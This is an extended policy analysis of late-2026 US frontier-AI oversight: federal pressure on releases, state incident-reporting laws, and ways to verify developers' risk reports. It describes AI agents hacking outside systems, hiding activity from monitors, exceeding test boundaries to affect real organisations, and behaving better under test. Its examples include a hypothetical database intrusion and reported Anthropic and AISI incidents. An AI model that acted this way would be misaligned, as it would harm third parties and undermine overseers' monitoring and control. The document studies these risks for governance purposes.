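The release of GPT-5.6 is the best evidence of de facto licensing. The company withheld the product from most customers while the government vetted the first users, although no known law required it to. The directive to Anthropic was closer to a product recall, since it came after release and rested on a legal power, even if officials stretched that power. It matters because it changed the next developer's calculations. The October statement is weaker evidence still, because officials wanted reports and repairs, and a company did not need their approval for anything.

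However, one clear case does not show that developers generally wait for approval. To show that, critics would need to know how many models have gone through the framework, whether officials asked for changes or delays, and whether any developer went ahead despite an objection. The administration has published none of this information, which makes the critics' claim hard to prove and its own denial hard to believe.

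### The case for the administration

The administration presents the June order as a security measure. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), emphasizes protecting government systems and critical infrastructure while keeping the United States ahead in AI. The Congressional Research Service interprets the order as an attempt to expand voluntary oversight without formal licensing.

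Its supporters can also defend intervening case by case. Mythos was so good at finding software flaws that officials worried about who could use it. If they had good evidence that a Chinese group had gained access, it would have been reckless to wait for Congress to pass an AI law, which might have taken years. On this view, a temporary restriction on two models was also lighter than a general licensing law, which would have burdened every developer to deal with a problem at one company.

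This is a reasonable defense of acting quickly, but a weaker defense of what officials did. A suspicion about one foreign group is a reason to cut off that group, or perhaps to pause foreign access while investigating. It is harder to see why that suspicion required excluding all foreign citizens, including engineers whom Anthropic needed to fix the problem. Dozens of prominent security experts also warned that the directive could weaken American defenses, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, said it set a precedent that American models can't do defensive research.

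An emergency also justifies a temporary measure better than a lasting one. Officials had six months before December to publish a standard for when they would restrict a model, and they could have written it narrowly enough to keep their freedom to act in a crisis.

### When official pressure breaks the law

Officials can try to persuade a company by asking for a model, criticizing a refusal, or arguing in public that releasing the model would be dangerous. But the First Amendment prohibits them from using threats to suppress speech that they could not lawfully ban.

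The leading case, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), involved a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not fine or prosecute anyone, but its notices mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions, and police visited a distributor to ask what he had done about the list. He stopped selling the books. The Supreme Court ruled that this was unconstitutional censorship, observing that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats". Lacking the power to punish anyone would therefore not be a complete defense for the SI Force.

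In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court ruled unanimously that the NRA could pursue its claim against Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator. Vullo had allegedly told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. She had also urged banks and insurers in writing to reconsider their ties to the NRA. A plaintiff must plausibly allege that an official's conduct, seen in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Lower courts consider the official's wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory power, whether the recipient saw the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned adverse consequences.

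By these standards, the October 9 statement looks threatening. It used the phrase "not optional", which sounds more like an order than persuasion, and warned that failures "will not be tolerated", although it didn't specify the consequences. One of the officials responsible for it runs an agency that investigates companies. We lack evidence of how developers understood the statement. Anthropic would struggle to argue that the threat forced it to report its incidents, because it had reported them before the statement appeared.

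A larger obstacle for a developer is that the coercion cases only stop officials from doing indirectly what the Constitution forbids them to do directly. Congress could probably require developers to report basic facts about incidents. If so, pressure to report the same facts might not violate the First Amendment, and the developer's complaint would be that Congress had not passed a law requiring the reports.

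A developer challenging limits on a model's release would have to show that releasing the model is protected speech, which courts haven't settled. A published algorithm is much like other scientific writing, but a file of weights is closer to a working machine, and judges may treat access to a chatbot as a commercial service. The developer would also have to prove that official pressure caused the delay. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that social media users who blamed federal officials for the removal of their posts lacked standing, largely because the platforms had their own reasons for removing such posts. OpenAI could likewise have had its own reasons to release GPT-5.6 gradually. Its best evidence that pressure caused the delay would be private messages in which officials linked the release to a penalty or mentioned what had just happened to Anthropic.

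The argument that officials lack authority to impose a waiting period would probably defeat an open licensing rule, but it offers less protection against informal pressure. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, points out that the June order cites no statute that could support compulsory licensing, and predicts that courts would immediately block any attempt to impose it without one. Informal demands are harder to challenge. Under the main federal law for suing agencies, courts can generally review only final decisions with legal consequences, and a request that a company may refuse usually has none.

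Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export control law from ordinary judicial review. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside their powers, but those claims are harder to win than a claim that an agency misread its rules.

### Why developers seldom sue

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have gone to court over the events of June, though AI developers have sued governments over other matters. xAI challenged California's training-data law, and Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March 2026 after the department labeled it a supply-chain risk.

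One reason is that, for most developers, negotiating will be faster than going to court. xAI waited more than two months for a first ruling in its California case. The government's access period under the June order lasts at most 30 days, and Anthropic's models were available again after 19 days. A judge can grant a temporary order within days in an emergency, but judges are reluctant to do so when officials say national security is at stake.

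A developer that won in court might not receive much compensation either. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Vullo*, an appeals court ruled in 2025 that the regulator was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough at the time. Suing individual federal officials for damages is even harder, since the Supreme Court refused in 2022 to allow such claims against them for retaliating against speech. A developer could realistically hope for a court order requiring officials to stop, but that would not compensate it for the customers it had already lost.

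The company also depends on the government in other ways, since the same administration buys AI systems, controls exports and decides which companies to investigate. A lawsuit over one model could harm the developer's relations with officials who will deal with its later models. It could also force the company to reveal internal messages about the model's dangers. Few companies want to argue publicly that they should not have to report that their software filed false visa applications.

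Some developers may not object to the pressure. A company that already shares its models loses little when officials press its rivals to do the same, and a government test may reassure its customers.

In both landmark cases, the businesses that officials pressured gave in, and someone else sued. Publishers sued over the pressure on a distributor in Rhode Island, and the NRA sued over the pressure on insurers in New York. In AI, the equivalent plaintiffs would be customers or researchers who lost access to a model. Those whom Anthropic cut off in June could point to a government directive, but anyone who had to wait for GPT-5.6 would first have to prove that officials, not OpenAI, had decided on the delay.

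## What must developers report under state law?

In October 2026, federal officials told AI developers that reporting incidents was "not optional", without citing a law. California already had a law requiring incident reports, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act take effect on January 1, 2027.

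All three laws require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report the most serious incidents to the state, but none gives officials the power to stop a model. Lawmakers defined reportable incidents so narrowly that a developer whose AI agent broke into another company's database would probably not have to report the break-in.

### Which companies the laws cover

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as following one template, and their definitions are nearly identical. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. The count includes any later training of the model, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. The New York State Senate's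 *S. 8828*, which contains the final version of the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same test.

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

The difference matters because the fines apply only to large developers. A start-up that has raised billions from investors and trained a frontier model, but sold very little, would have to report a serious incident by the same deadline as OpenAI. If it failed to report, it would not face a fine under any of the three laws. Its duty to report is legally binding but, without a penalty, falls short of a full reporting mandate.

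New York's law covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. It exempts academic research at accredited New York universities.

### What developers must publish

Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. It must cover how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it handles risks from models it uses in-house. New York requires the framework to describe these subjects "in detail", while the other two states require only a description of how the developer "approaches" each one.

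None of the laws specifies how safe a model must be. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of SB 53 that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state and international rules, finds that the most ambitious state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

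A large developer must follow its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a fine if it doesn't. If a developer commits in its framework not to release a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, releasing one would break the law. This is the closest any of the three laws comes to restricting a release, but the developer writes the restriction itself and can change it. It then has 30 days to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change, which seems to leave time to loosen a limit and release a model before explaining why.

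When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and state to what extent outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report if it contains the required information. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

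### What goes only to officials

Large developers must send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models in-house. Officials learn more about models the public may never see from these summaries than from anything else the laws require. The summaries are due every three months by default. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the state in writing, while in New York the state has to agree.

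The word "any" is a weakness here. The laws require a developer's framework to describe how the developer assesses internal use, and they require the developer to follow it, but they don't directly order assessments at set times. A company that planned one assessment a year would have little to send in the other three quarters.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to register. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays a share of the program's running costs. The statement mostly covers names, addresses, major owners and contact people. The state can set the statement's form and ask for more information, but neither law expressly lets it reject a complete statement because a model looks dangerous, as a licensing law might. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid fees,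 which comes to $365,000 plus fees for a full year.

Only Illinois requires independent audits, starting in 2028. Each year, a large developer must hire an auditor with no financial interest in the developer and give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, without redactions. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosures, but doesn't certify that any model is safe. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. State officials also receive only a redacted copy, even if they ask for more, so the auditor may learn things about the developer that they don't.

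| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start date** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| **Who receives incident reports** | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| **Usual deadline** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Deadline if lives are in imminent danger** | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
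| **Maximum fine per violation** | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| **Registration** | None | Every two years | Every year |
| **Independent audit** | None | None | Every year |
| **First anonymized summary of incidents** | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

Developers send the 24-hour notice to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police, which may not be the office that receives ordinary reports. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, since a developer counts as large only if that revenue exceeds $500 million. The fine would probably matter less to a leading developer than the publicity of a lawsuit by a state attorney general.

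All three laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests. They were also meant to exempt the summaries of internal-use risk, but New York's drafters seem to have cited the wrong section. The exemption covers summaries submitted under section 1421, while the duty to submit them is in section 1422. Illinois made a similar mistake with whistleblowers' reports, exempting those made under section 30 although the whistleblower rules are in section 20. Courts would probably read both clauses as the legislatures intended, but a journalist seeking the documents could contest that reading.

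### What counts as an incident

The three laws share a four-part definition of a "critical safety incident". One part covers unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, including theft or tampering, but only if it results in death or bodily injury. Another covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. A third covers loss of control of a model, if this causes death or bodily injury.

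The fourth part, the only one that doesn't require anyone to suffer harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk, and it doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to draw out that behavior.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

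Oddly, this definition means that if a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft under any of these laws until someone got hurt. The whistleblower chapter of California's SB 53 uses a broader definition, which also covers weight theft that causes only property damage. A court would notice that the legislators left property damage out of the developers' reporting duty.

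### An intrusion in which nobody is hurt

Suppose a large developer is testing an AI agent internally, and the agent enters another company's database. Engineers stop it after an hour, and nobody is hurt.

The first and third parts of the definition don't apply, because nobody died or was injured. The second is less clear. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so the more natural reading is that it materializes only when something on that scale happens. But an eager regulator could argue that one had materialized here and caused some harm. The agent carried out an unsupervised cyberattack, which is one of the kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, and the other company has at least had to pay for an investigation.

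The remaining ground for reporting is deception. If the agent found an open network connection and used it, it deceived nobody, and the developer would not have to report. If it disguised its traffic to evade the developer's monitoring, the developer has to consider two further questions.

The first question is whether the test was "designed to elicit this behavior". A cybersecurity test is designed to elicit hacking, not deception of the people running it, so the exception probably wouldn't apply, though a developer could argue that a realistic hacking test encourages concealment. The second question is whether the deception showed "materially increased" catastrophic risk. The laws don't specify what the increase is measured against or how large it must be to count as material, and the developer makes the first judgment. One company might decide that an agent able to hide an attack for an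 hour is more dangerous than anyone had thought, while another might say it already knew its models could do this.

Small changes to the facts would change the answer.

| What happened | Must a developer report it? |
|---|---|
| The agent used an open connection and hid nothing | Probably not |
| The intrusion cost the other company $2 million | Probably not |
| The agent hid its activity from the developer | Yes, if this showed materially increased catastrophic risk |
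| The developer lost control, the agent disabled a hospital's systems and a patient died | Yes |
| The attack did more than $1 billion in damage | Yes, unless humans were meaningfully supervising the agent and still had control of it |

The answers are the same in all three states because the definition is the same, but the deadlines differ. Suppose the agent enters the database on Monday, March 1, 2027. At noon on Thursday, March 4, engineers find logs showing that it hid its activity, and they conclude that it is much more dangerous than they had believed. The developer would have to report to New York's new office, the Illinois emergency management agency, and the Illinois attorney general by noon on Sunday, March 7. It would have until March 19 to report to California's Office of Emergency Services.

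The laws also differ on when the reporting period begins. In New York and Illinois, it begins once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't gain time by putting off a formal decision. California's 15 days run from "discovering the critical safety incident". A developer that took two months to analyze its logs could argue that it discovered the incident only when it finished the analysis.

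New York also limits where its law applies. If the developer built and tested the agent entirely in California and never offered it to anyone in New York, the law might not apply. But the statute doesn't say whether the model was "operating" partly in New York if the hacked database was on a server in Manhattan.

A required report can be very short. It must give the date, explain why the event qualifies and describe it in a "short and plain statement". All three laws also provide for the report to indicate whether the incident involved internal use.

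The example closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law as a state senator, considers that a mistake. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047, a broader AI safety bill.

OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but in August 2026 it also called for a stronger law, saying that California should amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had every reason to look cooperative that month. Still, it is hard to argue for leaving the law unchanged when both its author and a company it regulates want it to be stronger.

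### What a state can do with a report

State officials must review developers' incident reports and may share them. California can share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. CalMatters (2025) noted that even lawmakers may receive redacted copies. New York's office can send reports to any government body it chooses, and it must consider sending them to the attorney general. Illinois developers report directly to the attorney general.

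California and Illinois must weigh trade secrets and security before sharing a report, and New York may do so, but none of the laws restricts what the state can use a report for. An attorney general could therefore use a report as evidence against the company that filed it. If the report showed that the company had ignored its own framework, the company could be fined for that violation. The fine for failing to report is no larger, so a developer that has ignored its framework has a financial reason to withhold the report and risk being caught.

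Officials cannot use these laws to order a developer to pause training, delay a release or withdraw a model. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, describes all three as oversight laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A state could still warn a company that was at risk, ask the developer to hold back, or look for another law that applies. All three statutes leave existing remedies intact. In New York, for example, the attorney general can ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly breaking the law, and might try that against a developer that kept operating without registering. But the violation would be the failure to register, so the developer could end it by filing.

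New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in 2025. It would have required large developers to have documented and audited safety protocols as a condition of deployment, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. On March 27, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that repealed that text and replaced it with one much closer to California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley.

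Unlike California's officials, New York's office can write rules to carry out the final law and consider additional reporting requirements, including what developers must say after an incident. The office might use this power to ask about intrusions like the one in the example, but a developer would probably reply that the legislature had already defined reportable incidents and that an agency can't rewrite the definition. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to which models and companies the state's law covers. Its recommendations start in January 2027, and the legislature would have to adopt them.

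### SB 53's first year

SB 53 has been in force for 11 months, but the public doesn't know how many incident reports California has received. The reports are confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services' first anonymized summary is due on January 1, 2027. The attorney general's first summary of whistleblowers' reports is also due that month. Developers' summaries of internal-use risk are confidential too, and the law doesn't require the state to publish even a count of them.

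Even the January summary may be hard to interpret. If it shows no incidents, that could mean that nothing serious happened, that developers read the definition narrowly, or that somebody failed to report. The Hugging Face attack, one of the best-known AI incidents of the year, apparently wouldn't appear in it.

Enforcement would be easier to see, because the attorney general has to file a civil lawsuit to collect a fine. No lawsuit for failing to report under SB 53 appears to have become public. The state sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. That allegation concerns how OpenAI ran its tests rather than whether it told the state about them.

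Critics predicted weak enforcement before the law took effect. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for stronger AI rules, argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law offers no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks, so the state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The group also quoted Newsom's admission that the bill "does a little, not enough". The first year hasn't proved the critics right, since a law can work without lawsuits if companies comply. But outsiders have no evidence that companies complied with the confidential parts.

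*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is the fullest study of how California should put SB 53 into practice. It describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. In its account, the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. SB 53 is less thorough on the checking, because it requires no audits and gives officials no right to test a model.

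Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California must settle several basic questions early, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident information. They also say the state will need to get better at evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They point out that since the law passed, models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission. The present definition mostly leaves out events of this kind.

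Several contributors to the report have since joined organizations with a direct interest in the law. One member of the writing group now works for the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves show that few people specialize in this subject and that companies and regulators are recruiting from the same small group. They don't discredit the recommendations, and the state probably benefits from hiring someone who has studied the law closely.

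### Federal attempts to displace the state laws

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. According to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, the order claims that excessive state regulation will hold back innovation and make companies, especially start-ups, deal with 50 different sets of rules.

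The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify the state AI laws it considered onerous, and states with those laws could lose some federal broadband funding. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was then to consider adopting a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The president's advisers were to draft a bill for Congress that would spare state laws on certain subjects, such as child safety, but the order did not include catastrophic risk among them.

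An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. JD Supra's article advised companies to assume that the California and New York requirements remained fully in effect, because displacing them would take further action by an agency or a court. The FCC would have had trouble taking that action, because an agency can override state law only within the authority Congress has given it. Congress put the FCC in charge of communications by wire and radio, and it is very doubtful that this includes a developer's tests for biological weapons.

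If the disclosure standard had required developers to report anything, it would also have been a federal reporting mandate, an awkward fit with the administration's general preference for voluntary requests. If it had required nothing, a court might have doubted that state laws conflicted with it.

No such standard appears to have taken effect in the year since the order, and the Justice Department does not appear to have sued over any of the three frontier laws. Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (2026) found in March that states were still passing AI laws, and by June they were considering more than 1,500 AI bills, according to Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026). New York completed the RAISE Act three months after Trump signed the order. The Illinois bill, whose sponsors included many Republicans, passed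 the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0 in May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6.

The complaint about 50 sets of rules has some merit for AI regulation as a whole, where states are legislating on everything from hiring to deepfakes, but it is much weaker for the frontier laws. Only a few companies are large enough to face the full set of duties, and a developer that reports an incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) treats the three laws as a kind of national standard in the absence of a federal one. Wiley's lawyers, by contrast, called New York's law another "unique state standard". Their concern is reasonable given the separate registrations, fees and offices, and later states could add requirements that are harder to reconcile. The Illinois audit is already a bigger addition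 to California's model than anything New York added.

The administration still wants Congress to replace the state laws, and some of the bills now before Congress address whether to do so. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

The states also provide for federal incident-reporting rules that don't override their own. California and New York may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least as strict as their own rules. Illinois must look for one, but accepts it only if it also requires equivalent audits. A developer can then choose to follow the designated federal rules instead of the state's, though in New York it must still send the state copies of its reports.

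Federal guidance can qualify even if it is voluntary. Suppose the SI Force's planned warning system produced written standards as strict as California's, and California designated them. A developer could keep reporting to the state under SB 53 instead. But if it declared that it would follow the federal standards and then failed to meet them, it would violate California law, even though the federal government had only requested compliance. A large developer could be fined up to $1 million.

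## What information do officials need, and can they check it?

The three state laws make large developers summarize their assessments of in-house risks for officials, but don't specify what an assessment must contain. Researchers have proposed more detailed lists of what developers should report. Checking the reports is harder. Some of the best evidence on how to do it comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In autumn 2026, METR compared Anthropic's account of its risks with unpublished internal data.

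### What to report, and to whom

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose sending different information to governments, other developers and independent experts. They expect reporting to spread knowledge of risks, push developers toward safer practices and help policymakers see what needs regulating.

Only governments would receive information about development and deployment. This information covers how a developer trains its models, what training runs it plans and what people use the models for. Rivals could exploit these details, but officials need them to anticipate future developments.

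Information about risks and harms would also go to experts and other participating developers. It includes safety-test results, signs of dangerous capabilities, and incidents. Developers would also report near misses, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's database without hurting anyone, which the state laws mostly don't require them to report. The same recipients would learn about mitigations, such as safeguards, monitoring, and staff and customer screening, including cases where these failed.

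A developer would receive other companies' information only if it contributed its own. This would give companies a reason to join even without a legal requirement, though the most advanced developer may give its rivals more useful information than it gets back. Kolt worked on the paper at Google DeepMind, where two co-authors were based, so at least some people in the industry have thought seriously about such an exchange.

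The categories overlap, as Kolt and colleagues acknowledge. A new way of making a model follow instructions reduces risk but also makes the model more useful, so it is unclear whether rivals should learn about it. The paper gives examples from cybersecurity and biosecurity but doesn't draw a precise line between the categories.

A government agency that receives these reports must be able to keep secrets, understand the technical content and act impartially, and it needs the resources and legal authority to respond. Kolt and colleagues suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might each receive the reports in their own field.

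### Models that a company uses itself

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, by Jacob Charnock and three colleagues, covers models that developers use for sensitive internal work, such as AI research, producing training data, or testing other models. These include models that are also sold to the public. The paper sorts the information into four categories.

| Category | Example of a question | Benefit of disclosing | Risk of disclosing |
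|---|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | How do in-house models differ from public ones in areas such as hacking? | Outsiders can spot sudden jumps in ability | Rivals learn the company's research strategy and may speed up their own work |
| **Usage** | How long do models work without human direction? | Outsiders can judge how much damage an accident could do | Rivals learn how the company works, and weak oversight brings bad publicity |
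| **Safety mitigations** | Has the company tested whether a model can fool its monitors? | Experts can find weaknesses and help fix them | Attackers, or a misaligned model, can exploit the same weaknesses |
| **Governance** | Which uses does the company prohibit, and who has access? | Outsiders can judge whether insiders could misuse a model | The company may avoid examining itself, or excuse its practices by pointing to weaker rivals |

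Charnock and colleagues recommend giving the details only to regulators or trusted evaluators. This should keep them from rivals and thieves, but a regulator who reads them could still find the company's practices inadequate. The paper recommends that developers that can't answer everything start with how in-house models differ from public ones, what safeguards apply to them, which worrying behaviors the company monitors, and how much of the training process human experts review.

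### What release dates and compute thresholds miss

Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, uses it for research until September and then replaces it without releasing it. If the developer only has to report when it releases a model, officials will never hear about this one, even though it may have written much of the code for its successor.

Leaving out such models can also distort the public's picture of how fast AI is improving. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Scores from the company's unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend.

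Charnock and colleagues recommend a report every 90 days, or sooner if the developer's use of its models changes significantly. The 90-day deadline is easy to enforce. Reporting significant changes early could inform officials sooner, but it relies on the developer to notice a change and decide that it is significant.

A compute threshold has a different weakness, because it counts the computing used to train a model but not the computing used to run it. A developer could train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, just under the states' threshold of 10^26, then let it work on each problem for a hundred times longer than a customer would pay for, or run many copies and keep the best answer. Either could make the model much more capable in practice, but it would still fall below the threshold. To catch this, officials could ask the company what share of its computing for running models goes to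 internal use.

Leading developers train models above the compute threshold, so the state laws already cover them as companies. The gap matters more for smaller developers and for leading developers' smaller models. Although a compute threshold is a reasonable way to choose which companies must report, it is a poor way to choose which of their models officials should hear about.

### Ways of checking

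A government could rely on the company's own report or check it in several ways, each with different blind spots.

| Method | What it can detect | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-report** | Anything the company knows, including its own mistakes | Whatever the company overlooks or leaves out |
| **Outside audit** | Differences between a company's written policy and its practice | Dangers that the policy doesn't cover |
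| **Government testing** | What a model can do and how it behaves in tests | How the company uses the model |
| **Evaluators inside the company** | Internal use and weak internal safeguards | Anything the company declines to show them |
| **Whistleblowers** | Deliberate concealment | Problems that no employee notices or dares to report |

Self-reports can contain facts that outsiders would struggle to discover. For example, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists lapses that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report, including a case in which AI agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions.

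But a company can be candid and still be wrong about its own systems. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of records, which revealed a fourth break-in, from January. Staff found these records in August only because they were collecting material to show METR, an outside organization. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

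An outside auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but it is much harder to confirm that passing them makes a model safe. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't make standardized safety claims that anyone could cleanly prove or disprove. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. The auditors that companies promised to hire under the September accord will face this problem.

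Government testers can discover behavior that the developer has not reported. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. The test revealed this behavior but also caused harm, and the institute no longer leaves internet access on by default.

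A model may also behave better when it recognizes it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this may happen more often than the company believes. Even the best test can't show officials whether the company lets the same model change its training code without review.

Evaluators working inside a company can look into that. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace, though Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. In an earlier project, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

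Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared this arrangement to the government supervisors inside some banks. Gyges (2026) responds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The point about authority is hard to dispute, since a bank can't dismiss its government supervisors. The point about closeness also deserves attention, but METR has since published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic.

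Whistleblowers matter most when a company hides something on purpose. If managers decided that an alarming risk assessment was too damaging to send to California, testing the model wouldn't reveal that the document existed, but the employee who wrote it could. Legal protection makes that employee more likely to speak. Still, one employee may know only some of the facts, so officials would need other records to check that employee's account.

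### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's Risk Reports assess whether its models could cause a catastrophe. The company publishes a redacted version and keeps a fuller one private.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of the February report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". If METR had seen only the report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

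The August report covered Anthropic's models as of July 15, including an unreleased one. In one section, the company argued that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely, partly because hidden, severe misalignment was very unlikely and partly because its safeguards would probably limit the damage. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the private version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

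Jurkovic and colleagues also thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment. Examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their reason for thinking the risk was low matters because models are becoming more capable, and limited capability may not keep the next ones safe.

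METR had far more access for its November work, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Faster research could bring dangerous capabilities sooner, leaving less time to prepare. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews with employees and studied data on training, staffing and AI use, as well as test scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze the data. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and did not try them.

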